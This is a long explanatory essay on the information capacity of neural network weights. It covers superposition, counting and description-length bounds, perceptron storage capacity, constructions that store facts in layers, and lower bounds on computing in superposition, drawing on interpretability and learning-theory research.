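# How much knowledge and computation a neural network's weights can hold

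## How a network can have more parts than weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training changes the weights little by little until the function gives useful outputs. Because no engineer chooses the values, a finished network comes with no explanation of how it works, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to supply one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's usual procedure as breaking the network into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and then testing the hypothesis.

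Breaking a network up can yield more parts than the network has weights. Whether a network of a million weights can contain ten million separate pieces of knowledge or computation depends on what "separate" means, and on the difference between how long a list is and how much information it takes to write it down.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's parameters sit in matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), which belong to layers that act one after another. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its matrices, usually with a simple nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, with one activation. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models,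 the text first becomes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector, which the layers update, is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and the layers between them, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), apply neurons to each token's stream separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to what is already in the stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's first vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

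The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, and about as many neurons in the later layers take their input from it.

### Bits and entropy

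Information is measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely names takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough, since ten answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. Claude Shannon, whose 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* founded information theory, pointed out that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. N such devices can store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states and the base-2 logarithm of 2^N is N. A computer stores each of a network's weights in a fixed number of two-state devices, often 16, which puts a hard limit on how much information the weights can hold.

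If some possibilities are likelier than others, the outcome is worth less on average, and entropy is the name for that average. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. If 1,000 names were equally common, the entropy of a name would be about 10 bits. If half of all people had one name and the other half shared the remaining 999 equally, it would be about 6 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on meaning, which Shannon called irrelevant to the engineering problem. A weight full of noise takes as much storage as one that helps to recall a capital city.

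The entropy of a collection equals the sum of the separate entropies only if the items are independent, and otherwise it is smaller. If we toss a fair coin ten times, we can record whether the two results match for each of the 45 pairs of tosses. Each entry has one bit of entropy on its own, because a match is as likely as a mismatch. All 45 together have only nine bits, because the comparisons of the first toss with the other nine determine the rest. Ten tosses can therefore produce 45 entries with one bit each, because the entries are not independent.

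### Features and superposition

The activations at one point in a network are the coordinates of an arrow in a space with one dimension per activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. The further the arrow extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Researchers have found features for curves and dog heads in image models, and for particular famous people in language models. When several features are present, their arrows add.

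Some neurons respond to a single feature, but many respond to several unrelated ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that single-feature neurons are rare in language models. They explain this by superposition, in which a network can represent or compute with more features than it has neurons or dimensions. Superposition causes some interference, which is the unwanted effect of one feature or circuit on another that shares its neurons or dimensions.

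Three features in a plane show how this works. A plane has two dimensions, so only two directions can be at right angles. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from a common centre and 120 degrees apart, can represent features A, B and C. Each feature's strength is read from how far the current arrow extends along that feature's direction. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −½ each. Those two false readings are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves exactly the right reading for all three features.

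Features interfere with each other when they occur together. If A and B are both present, their arrows add up to one that points directly away from C, and A and B each read ½ instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three appears independently on one input in a hundred, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or roughly one in a hundred of the inputs where any of them appears.

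Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, and the networks learned such arrangements in training. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was present about 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon. A network without the ReLU did not benefit from superposition at any level of sparsity. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks.

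For real models, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Anthropic trained such dictionaries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that these dictionaries hold 83, 333 and 2,833 features per dimension of the model's residual stream, assuming it has 12,000 dimensions, a figure borrowed from GPT-3. The post adds that its author's team mostly used a ratio of 2. These ratios mostly reflect the choices of researchers, who set the dictionary's size before training, so a dictionary of 34 million entries does not show that the model has 34 million features.

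People also count different things as "features," so a feature count means little until its author says which kind was counted. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four uses of the word: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit diagram. Elhage and colleagues tried three working definitions and did not commit to any.

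### Components and mechanisms

A feature is something the network represents. Interpretability researchers also want to find the parts that perform the network's computation. A component is any part that a decomposition method returns. A mechanism is a part of the network's learned algorithm that does an identifiable job, such as recalling one fact or computing one logical gate. A component may not be a mechanism, so calling it one requires evidence.

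Neurons, attention heads and whole layers are ready-made units, but they make poor mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and single heads respond to unrelated things, and that some representations seem to span several layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, concede that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but it is needlessly long and doesn't follow the network's real structure. Their example of a mechanism is the knowledge that the sky is blue, which a network might store using many neurons scattered over many layers. They contend that a single vector in parameter space, meaning one pattern of contributions to all the weights, still carries this fact and nothing else. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while subtracting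 the vector from the weights should have no effect on any other input.

Braun and colleagues would call a set of components mechanisms if they add up to the network's weights, only a few are needed on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. These conditions come from the principle that the best description is the shortest one, and they don't limit the number of components. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) build components from subcomponents, each a piece of a single weight matrix made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. They allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows and columns, to find mechanisms that work on features in superposition. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, 1,000 subcomponents already take two million numbers to write out, twice as many as the matrix contains. Bushnaq and colleagues note in a footnote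 that one must first accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toys. Whether they do is a serious question, because nobody has a list of a language model's mechanisms to compare the results with, whereas a researcher often knows the mechanisms of a toy network, having designed its task.

### Virtual weights and the puzzle

The quickest way to get more parts than weights is to count connections as parts. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the direct effect of an earlier layer on a later one is the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. Elhage and colleagues named the entries of this product virtual weights. The idea extends to anything with a direction in the stream, so there is a virtual weight between any two features, and also between a token in the text and a possible next token.

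These tables get large quickly. Elhage and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They multiplied the weight matrices along the path through one attention head to get a table linking each token the head might attend to with each token the model might then predict. The table has about 2.5 billion entries. If the stream has 1,000 dimensions, the matrices behind the table hold only some 100 million numbers, one for every 25 entries. Each entry can be read on its own, and many make immediate sense, but they call the table as a whole "a giant pile of cards".

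When features are in superposition, the number of connections between input and output features grows with the square of the number of features, while the number of weights stays fixed. For example, a matrix that maps 1,000 dimensions to 1,000 dimensions has a million weights. With 10,000 input features and 10,000 output features, each input feature has some effect on each output feature, which makes 100 million connections, or 100 for every weight. With ten times as many features on both sides, there would be 10,000 connections for every weight.

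Some of these connections serve no purpose and arise only because features share dimensions. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) estimate in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even the helpful connections in a one-layer transformer outnumber its parameters.

A network can therefore have far more parts than weights, and those parts can still be useful. But the connections cannot all be independent. Once the feature directions are given, a million weights determine all 100 million connections, just as ten coins determine 45 pairwise comparisons, and changing one weight shifts many connections together. This leaves open what the number of weights does limit, and how large that limit is in practice for networks trained in the ordinary way, which may use their weights wastefully.

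The answers matter most to people who hope to list everything a model does. Turner, Wu and Batson describe this goal as reading a network the way one reads a computer program. Sharkey and colleagues name practical aims behind it, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how a model will act in untested situations. A complete list would help with both, but if the number of parts has no limit, a longer list isn't evidence of being closer to complete. Researchers can instead check a list against a limit on total content. If the entries together would need more information than the weights can hold, some of that information came from elsewhere, perhaps from the method that produced the list.

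Researchers have approached the two questions in several ways. Some count the distinct networks that a given number of bits can specify, or prove how many features and small computations fit into a layer of a given width. Others construct networks by hand to show that a certain density is possible. Still others train networks on invented facts and random text, so that they know beforehand exactly how many bits there are to learn, or compress the weights of existing language models until the models start to fail. The most direct evidence on parts comes from attempts to take trained networks apart and count the parts.

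## Counting arguments: how many bits a set of weights can specify

In a network with a fixed architecture, the weights alone determine which function the network computes, so it can compute at most one function per setting of the weights. W weights of b bits each have 2^(bW) possible settings, so they can specify at most bW bits. The number of distinct functions is smaller than 2^(bW) because different settings can produce the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves every output unchanged.

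Suppose a network has to answer K questions, each with V possible answers. There are V ways to answer the first question, V ways to answer the second, and so on, which makes V^K possible lists of answers. One setting of the weights produces one list. A network that can hold whichever list its trainers choose therefore needs at least as many settings as there are lists:

2^(bW) ≥ V^K.

Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives the counting bound:

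bW ≥ K log₂ V.

For example, a network with a million 16-bit weights can hold at most 16 million bits. If there are 1,000 towns where a person could have been born, each birthplace takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, so the network can hold the birthplaces of at most 1.6 million people. A list for two million people would need 19.9 million bits, which is 3.9 million too many. At most one in 2^(3.9 million) such lists has a setting of the weights that produces it, so the network cannot learn almost all of them, however long the training lasts.

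The argument does not depend on layers, neurons or training. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, state it as a theorem for any class of model: with a constant number of bits per weight, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to K log V. It does require the engineers to choose the architecture before they see the facts, because wiring chosen afterwards can also carry information. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, cover this case by also counting the bits needed to identify the two neurons each weight connects, which is at most 2 log₂ U bits per weight in a network of U neurons. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 27 bits, more than the value of a 16-bit weight takes.

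### Description length

The counting bound applies to a network that must be able to store any list, but a particular list may need far fewer bits. If everyone on it was born in Paris, one short sentence can replace two million entries. The description length of an object is the number of bits in its shortest description under an agreed code.

Few objects have short descriptions, because there are few short strings. Fewer than 2^n strings are shorter than n bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the possible lists of birthplaces has a description more than ten bits shorter than K log₂ V. A list drawn at random is therefore almost certainly incompressible, so researchers train a network on random facts to measure its capacity.

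Real data usually mixes regularity with accident, and a two-part code describes the two separately. The total length for data D with a model M is

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D|M) is the number that describe the data to someone who already has the model. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain, the second term is the loss that language models minimise in training. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, recording that answer costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p is ½, 3 bits when p is ⅛, and almost nothing when the model is nearly certain.

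*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) computes both terms for small networks that predict the next symbol in artificial languages. In one language, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. An evolutionary search started from a network that predicts this language perfectly and modified it. When the search minimised the sum of the two terms, it ended with a network of 139 bits, with 1,529 bits to record the training data, 1,668 in all. When it minimised the training loss alone, under a cap on size, it ended with a network of 430 bits and 1,488 bits of data, 1,918 in all. The second network was 291 bits larger but shortened the data by only 41 bits. It had memorised chance patterns in the training sample, and its loss on test strings was 13% above the optimum.

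The number of bits also depends on the code used to write the weights. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits needed for the numerator and denominator, so 1/10 takes few bits, while 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes many more although it is smaller. Keeping weights small therefore doesn't guarantee that they contain little information. They point out that a network could in principle encode an entire corpus in the digits of a single weight.

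A trained network can also have a description much shorter than its raw ceiling. Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same untrained model, training program and inputs, but only Alice has the correct labels. To give Bob the trained model, Alice can send him the labels instead of billions of weights, and Bob can repeat the training to get identical weights. Given what Bob already has, the trained weights contain no more information than the labels, however many weights there are.

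### Parts that share structure

To describe two parts A and B of a network, one can write down the shortest description of A and then the shortest description of B. If the code marks where each description ends, the result is a valid description of the pair. The shortest description of the pair can't be longer than this one, so

L(A, B) ≤ L(A) + L(B).

The left side is smaller whenever knowing A helps to describe B, because the joint description can then give their common structure just once. The two sides are equal only if the parts share nothing. Adding parts one at a time extends the inequality to any number of them, so the joint description length of a set is at most the sum of the separate description lengths and can be much less.

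A multiplication table shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each entry in a 100 by 100 table is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Mathematicians call such a table rank-one. Writing out its 10,000 entries at 16 bits each takes 160,000 bits, but writing out the 200 row and column numbers takes only 3,200. If no entry is zero, the 199 entries in the first row and first column determine the other 9,801, even though no single entry looks redundant. Any entry equals the first entry in its row times the first entry in its column, divided by the top-left entry.

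The same reasoning applies to a network's parts. If a fixed procedure computes all of them from the weights, their joint description length is at most the raw ceiling plus the length of the procedure. Neither the sum of their separate description lengths nor the number of parts is limited in this way, because one can always list more comparisons, as with the pairs of coin tosses. The bound limits the number of parts only if each part adds some minimum amount of information that the others don't supply. If every part added 100 bits, a network with a raw ceiling of 16 million bits could hold at most 160,000 of them.

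### Tables and rules

A network has to store birthplaces one by one, but it can often compute other kinds of answers. Addition modulo 113 is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 112 + 1 gives 0. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and each answer is one of 113 numbers, which takes 6.82 bits to specify. A table of 12,769 arbitrary answers would therefore take about 87,000 bits.

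The actual table has patterns that allow a shorter description. Because a + b equals b + a, 6,441 of the entries are enough, which take about 44,000 bits. Each row is also the row above it shifted by one place, so one row and the shifting rule specify the whole table. The full rule is to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. In a common programming language this takes nine characters, or 72 bits for a reader who knows the language.

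A network that learned the rule would answer all 12,769 questions correctly without containing 87,000 bits of knowledge. The number of correct answers measures a network's knowledge only when the answers are independent of one another. The 139-bit network of Abudy and colleagues gives the right probabilities for a language with infinitely many strings, so a table of its answers would be infinitely long.

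Nobody can be sure of having found the shortest description, so any description found gives only an upper limit on its length. Abudy and colleagues built a network by hand for a language of nested additions, such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and it took 967 bits to describe. Their search found a network that predicted test strings just as well and took 431 bits to describe.

Counting still places one limit on computation, since a network whose weights hold at most bW bits can implement at most 2^(bW) different functions. To be able to implement any rule from a very large collection, a network therefore needs enough bits to specify which one. A fixed set of simple rules takes few bits to specify, so the network may run out of room in its layers first. Separate proofs about computing in superposition deal with that limit.

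### Allowing for mistakes

A network that may make mistakes needs fewer bits. Suppose it has to recall N random yes/no labels and may get 10% of them wrong. Any list of answers it gives is then good enough for every true list that differs from it in at most a tenth of the places. For large N there are about 2^(0.47N) such lists, where 0.47 is the entropy of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. To be ready for all 2^N true lists, the network must be able to produce at least

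2^N / 2^(0.47N) = 2^(0.53N)

different lists of answers, which takes 0.53 bits per label. For long lists, good codes come as close to this figure as one likes.

Reaching 90% accuracy takes surprisingly few bits. Storing 80% of the labels exactly and guessing the rest, half of which will be right by luck, takes 0.8 bits per label. A code that spreads its errors over the whole list needs fewer, though at 99% accuracy it still needs 0.92. The reduction is proportionally smaller when there are more possible answers. With 1,000 towns, recalling 90% of the birthplaces takes about 8.5 bits each, compared with 9.97 for recalling all of them.

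Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove a related limit on loss, which takes into account how confident the network is in each answer. If a model of B bits has to recall randomly chosen answers, each one of M possibilities, and the questions are ranked from most to least frequent, its average loss is at least log M times the total frequency of all questions after about the first B/log M. If two million people's birthplaces come up equally often and the model has 10 million bits, it has room for about half of them, and its loss can't fall below about 5 bits per question. The limit is lower if some questions are more frequent than others, because the model can use its bits for the common ones.

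### Memorising with fewer weights than facts

Some theorems seem to break the counting bound. Kajitsuka and Sato prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) that a transformer can memorise labels for N input sequences with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million labels would then need about a thousand weights. At 16 bits each, those weights hold only 16,000 bits, but a million random yes/no labels contain a million bits.

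The theorem places no fixed limit on the number of bits in each weight. Its construction uses about √N weights with about √N bits each, or about N bits in total. Kajitsuka and Sato note that about N bits is the least that could work, because N inputs have 2^N possible yes/no labellings. In the example, each of the thousand weights would need about a thousand bits. If the wiring carries no information, a million labels need at least 62,500 ordinary 16-bit weights.

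The method comes from Vardi and colleagues, who proved the corresponding result for networks without attention. Their network first turns each input into a position on a number line. It divides the million positions into about a thousand groups of a thousand and stores two very long whole numbers for each group. One contains the digits of the group's positions, one after another, and the other contains the digits of their labels in the same order. The remaining layers read the first number piece by piece until a piece matches the input's position, then output the corresponding piece of the second. Each layer extracts only a little, so the network must be about √N layers deep, although it is only 12 neurons wide. Kajitsuka and Sato add one attention layer that only averages, which is enough to give each sequence its own number.

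Vardi and colleagues also show that the long weights are unavoidable. A network that memorises N labels with N^(1−ε) parameters, for any ε between 0 and ½, needs roughly N^ε bits per parameter. Even weights of unlimited precision can't bring the number of parameters much below √N. The construction also requires the inputs to be well separated, because without this the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to N.

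These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training is unlikely to find them. Nichani and colleagues call such constructions unwieldy and note that a network can't learn them at realistic precision. For networks in use, whose weights have 16 bits or fewer, the theorems offer no way to exceed the raw ceiling.

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) describes another apparent exception. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest network that could memorise them all. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the narrowest network had 4,617 weights in its attention and MLP layers. Each answer was one of 16,640 entities, so specifying it takes 14 bits, and specifying all the answers takes about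 700,000 bits. If those 4,617 weights held everything, each would contain about 150 bits, several times the number a computer uses to store a weight.

Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, the only other place that could hold it, which has a learned vector for every entity. The table grows with the number of entities, and at the largest size it contained 99% of all parameters. Basareh and colleagues also counted every parameter and found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes. Their result on width is real, but it describes how little of the network lies outside the table.

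### Two patterns per weight in the perceptron

The raw ceiling gives no useful limit for a network whose weights can be any real number, since one such number can have infinitely many digits. But researchers have known for decades that a single neuron with real-valued weights has a definite capacity. The perceptron is a neuron that multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise. Its storage capacity is the number of random patterns with random yes/no labels it can classify correctly, divided by the number of weights.

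A perceptron with two weights divides a plane with a line through its centre, labelling points on one side yes and points on the other no. If there are four points on the plane, the line crosses each of them twice as it turns through a full circle, and each crossing changes one label. The line can therefore produce eight of the 16 possible labellings. For any N, a perceptron with N weights can produce exactly half of the possible labellings of 2N points. When N is large, almost every labelling is possible with slightly fewer than two points per weight, and almost none is possible with slightly more.

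This geometric argument is due to Thomas Cover. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure by another method. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) describes how she calculated the fraction of all weight settings that fit every pattern. This fraction shrinks as patterns are added, and the capacity is the point at which it vanishes. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) gives the result as exactly two patterns per weight. A random yes/no label carries one bit, so the perceptron stores two bits per weight, however precise its weights are. Unlike a deep network, a single neuron can't unpack a long weight digit by digit.

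The figure falls if the sum must clear zero by a margin, so that small errors in the input don't change the answer. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) finds two associations per weight for a related model with a d by d matrix of weights, but only when the margin κ is zero. For large margins, the capacity is about 1/(dκ²) associations per weight. With d = 1,000 and a margin of 1, that is one association for every thousand weights.

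The capacity also falls if each weight can only be +1 or −1. N such weights hold N bits, so counting gives a limit of 1 pattern per weight. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proves that the capacity is at most about 0.833, the value the physicists Krauth and Mézard conjectured in 1989. An earlier proof by Ding and Sun gives the matching lower limit. Both proofs depend on numerical conditions that plots support, while a separate proof without such conditions puts the capacity below 0.847. The counting limit is too high because it relies on the average number of weight settings that fit all the patterns. Each new pattern halves that average, but rare collections of patterns that a great many settings fit pull it up, so for a typical collection the settings run out sooner.

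In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) also measured two bits per weight, in language models trained on invented facts. Nobody has derived their number from Gardner's or the reverse, and the two describe different things. Gardner's figure is the most that the best possible weights could achieve in one neuron with no margin, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured what training achieved in networks with many layers. Measurements on other networks give different figures, which is evidence against Gardner's result being the explanation. Morris (2025) and seven co-authors measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random text, and *Memory 2*, a post on a research blog, reports about 2.4 for a small two-layer network and lists the reason for that figure among its open questions.

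### Layers built to store facts

The counting bound is an upper limit on how much the weights can store, and a construction gives a lower limit on that capacity. Nichani and colleagues store facts in a single d by d matrix. They assign each key and each value a random vector of length 1. For each fact, they take the outer product of the value's vector and the key's vector, which is a rank-one matrix, and they add these matrices together. Multiplying the sum by a key's vector gives a vector close to that of the correct value, and the answer is the value whose vector best matches the result.

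Keys at right angles to one another would not interfere, but only d of them would fit. With random vectors, each query returns the right value at a strength of about 1, plus traces of all the others. In the score for any wrong value, each stored fact contributes a random amount of about 1/d, positive or negative, and N such amounts add up to about √N/d. For d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, that is 0.1, and even the highest of the 10,000 wrong scores is typically less than half the right one. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in proportion to d², which is the number of weights.

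The matrix is the sum of 10,000 rank-one pieces. Like the subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues, these pieces take far more numbers to write out than the matrix contains. But if the key and value vectors are already known, each piece takes only about 13 bits to specify which value it uses, or about 133,000 bits for all of them. Nichani and colleagues leave the vectors themselves out of the count, on the grounds that they are random and unrelated to the facts. In the networks of Basareh and colleagues, however, the vectors were trained and held most of the information.

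The construction is optimal only up to logarithmic factors, which can be large. A million 16-bit weights can store at most 16 million bits, and the 10,000 facts in the example use less than 1% of that. Nichani and colleagues prove similar results for MLP layers and for one-layer transformers, where either the attention weights or the MLP weights can hold the facts. They also trained such transformers and found that the number of facts recalled with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

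Garcia and colleagues come closer to the bound. Their MLP multiplies the key by two random matrices, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and applies a final matrix that a formula computes from the facts. For F facts, an MLP with m neurons and vectors of d dimensions, the right answer beats every wrong one by at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant. This stays above zero as long as the number of weights grows in proportion to F log F, which is the rate that the counting bound requires. The match is in the number of weights: at limited precision, the total number of bits still exceeds the bound by a logarithmic factor.

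Inside a transformer, the right answer has to win by a definite margin, because the attention layer before the MLP delivers a slightly distorted key. Garcia and colleagues show that their construction can provide this margin at the same rate if the distortion is limited. They also used MLPs of this kind to edit facts. Because every fact contributes to the whole final matrix, they replaced the old MLP with a new one, computed or trained with the revised set of facts, rather than looking for the weights that held a particular fact. With 10% of the facts changed, a transformer with a newly trained MLP scored 0.999 out of 1 on a standard measure of editing, compared with 0.55 for the best existing method.

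Their formulas still store fewer facts per parameter than training does. To store the same number of facts, the construction of Nichani and colleagues needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best version by Garcia and colleagues. That version needs about 6 to 10 times as many as an MLP trained by gradient descent, the ordinary method of adjusting weights step by step.

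## Proofs about superposition: storing features and computing with them

A layer represents a feature if a later step can read the feature's value from the layer's activations. It computes a feature if it works out a new value, such as whether two earlier features are both present. The limits on representing and computing features are very different, though discussions of superposition often conflate the two. The number of features a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width. For the tasks researchers have analysed, the number it can compute grows at most as about the square of the width, as does the number of weights.

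### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another. It has far more if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, and choosing directions at random is enough to find them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a short proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They represent each direction by a vector of length 1 whose d entries are each chosen at random to be 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two directions (the false reading for one feature when only the other is present) is then the average of d random numbers, each +1 or −1. The probability that this average is further from zero than a limit μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).

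Among m directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is less than

m² e^(−dμ²/2).

As long as this is no more than 1, at least one choice of directions has no overlap above μ. The condition holds for every m up to e^(dμ²/4), a limit that squares when d doubles. With an allowed overlap of 0.2, which means angles between about 78 and 102 degrees, 1,000 dimensions have room for at least 22,000 directions, 2,000 dimensions for 485 million, and 4,000 dimensions for more than 10^17.

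The same fact follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. They showed that any m points can be mapped into a space of about (log m)/ε² dimensions while changing the distances between them by at most a fraction ε. Mapping m orthogonal unit vectors gives m nearly orthogonal directions in a number of dimensions proportional to log m.

Having exponentially many directions does not mean the activations hold an exponential amount of information. If exactly ten of a million features are active, there are about 3 × 10^53 possible sets of ten, so identifying the active set takes only 178 bits.

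### Reading several features at once

One small overlap does little harm, but overlaps add up when k features are active. In the worst case they all have the same sign, so keeping the total error below ε requires each overlap to be below ε/k. Putting μ = ε/k into the bound above gives

d ≈ 4k² ln m / ε².

For a million features, with ten active and an error below ½ (just small enough to tell a 1 from a 0), this comes to about 22,000 dimensions. Twenty active features would need four times as many.

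Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better. If every reading is a weighted sum of the activations, and the error must stay below ε for every possible set of k active features, the layer needs on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. This holds even if the network writes a feature in one direction and reads it in another. The proof uses a table with m rows and m columns, where the entry in row i and column j is the reading for feature i when only feature j is present. Ideally the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But because all the readings pass through d dimensions, the table has rank at most d, and Noga Alon proved that such a table cannot be very close to the ideal one unless d is large. If d is too small, every large enough selection of features therefore contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that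 some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it, and at least k of those shift its reading in the same direction. When only k such features are active, the error exceeds ε.

Ordinary compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions because it can search for the features. A typical method considers every combination of feature strengths that could have produced the activations and picks the one with the smallest total strength, which recovers the features exactly. A neuron in the next layer can't do this search, because it only takes a weighted sum, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that the constant and the ReLU do not remove the k² requirement, since neither can reverse the order of two weighted sums.

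Most of the k² cost comes from demanding success on every possible input. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one fixed set of active features and chooses the directions at random. Positive and negative overlaps then largely cancel, and k of them add up to about √k times a typical overlap instead of k times. With no other noise, it is enough to have

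d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

where δ is the probability of failure. In the example with ten active features out of a million, a 1% chance of failure requires about 1,500 dimensions instead of 22,000. Vompa considers this the regime in which networks typically operate. But training does not choose directions at random, so features that often occur together could interfere either less or more than the formula predicts.

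### Why readable features are not yet computed

Even if a layer represents a billion features, the next layer can't read them all. As Garg and colleagues point out, a next layer with 1,000 neurons makes only 1,000 readings. Any limit on computation has to count the neurons and weights that do the reading as well as the dimensions they read from.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse a case where the two counts are very different. An activation vector stores m yes/no features in random directions, with k of them active, and a separate unit for each pair of features computes their AND, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Each unit reads its two features from the vector and outputs 1 if their sum, which is about 0, 1 or 2, exceeds a threshold. When k is very small compared with m, the vector needs between 2k ln m and 16k ln m dimensions, depending on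 the threshold and on what counts as success. Moving the threshold from 1.5 towards 2 prevents more errors than it causes, because pairs with one active member far outnumber pairs with two.

The number of dimensions needed depends on how success is defined. Making it nearly certain that all outputs are right takes 2k ln m dimensions with the best threshold. Bringing the average number of wrong outputs close to zero takes twice as many, because units that share a feature tend to fail together, so a rare bad draw can cause many errors at once.

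All these widths are small, but they don't include the number of units. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and each pair has its own unit. A network that computes in superposition must use far fewer units.

### Counting the permutations

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for this kind of computation. Their simplest task is to rearrange m' features: when input feature 1 is active, output feature 7 might have to come on, and so on, with a different output for each input. There are m'! = m' × (m' − 1) × … × 1 such rearrangements, or permutations. If a single architecture has to be able to carry out any of them, with only the weights deciding which, then each permutation needs its own setting of the weights. By the counting bound, the weights must hold at least

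log₂(m'!) ≈ m' log₂ m' − 1.44m' bits.

For m' = 1,024, this is 8,769 bits, or about 8.6 bits per feature. A table of 1,024 independent answers would take 10 bits per entry, or 10,240 in all. A permutation takes fewer because it can't use the same output twice.

Allowing mistakes lowers the number of bits required only moderately. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, with ε below ½, two permutations that differ on more than 2ε of the inputs still need different weights, because no single set of answers is correct on enough inputs for both. Adler and Shavit show that there is always a set of at least ((1 − 2ε)m')! permutations that all differ from one another by this much. With 1,024 features and 10% errors, the network still needs about 6,750 bits.

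The same argument applies to a network that computes the AND of each of m' different pairs of input features and outputs the results in whatever order its trainers choose. There are m'! possible orders, so the weights again need about m' log m' bits. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound is weaker, because the weights only have to specify which pairs are on the list. When the list contains every possible pair, there is nothing to specify and the bound disappears.

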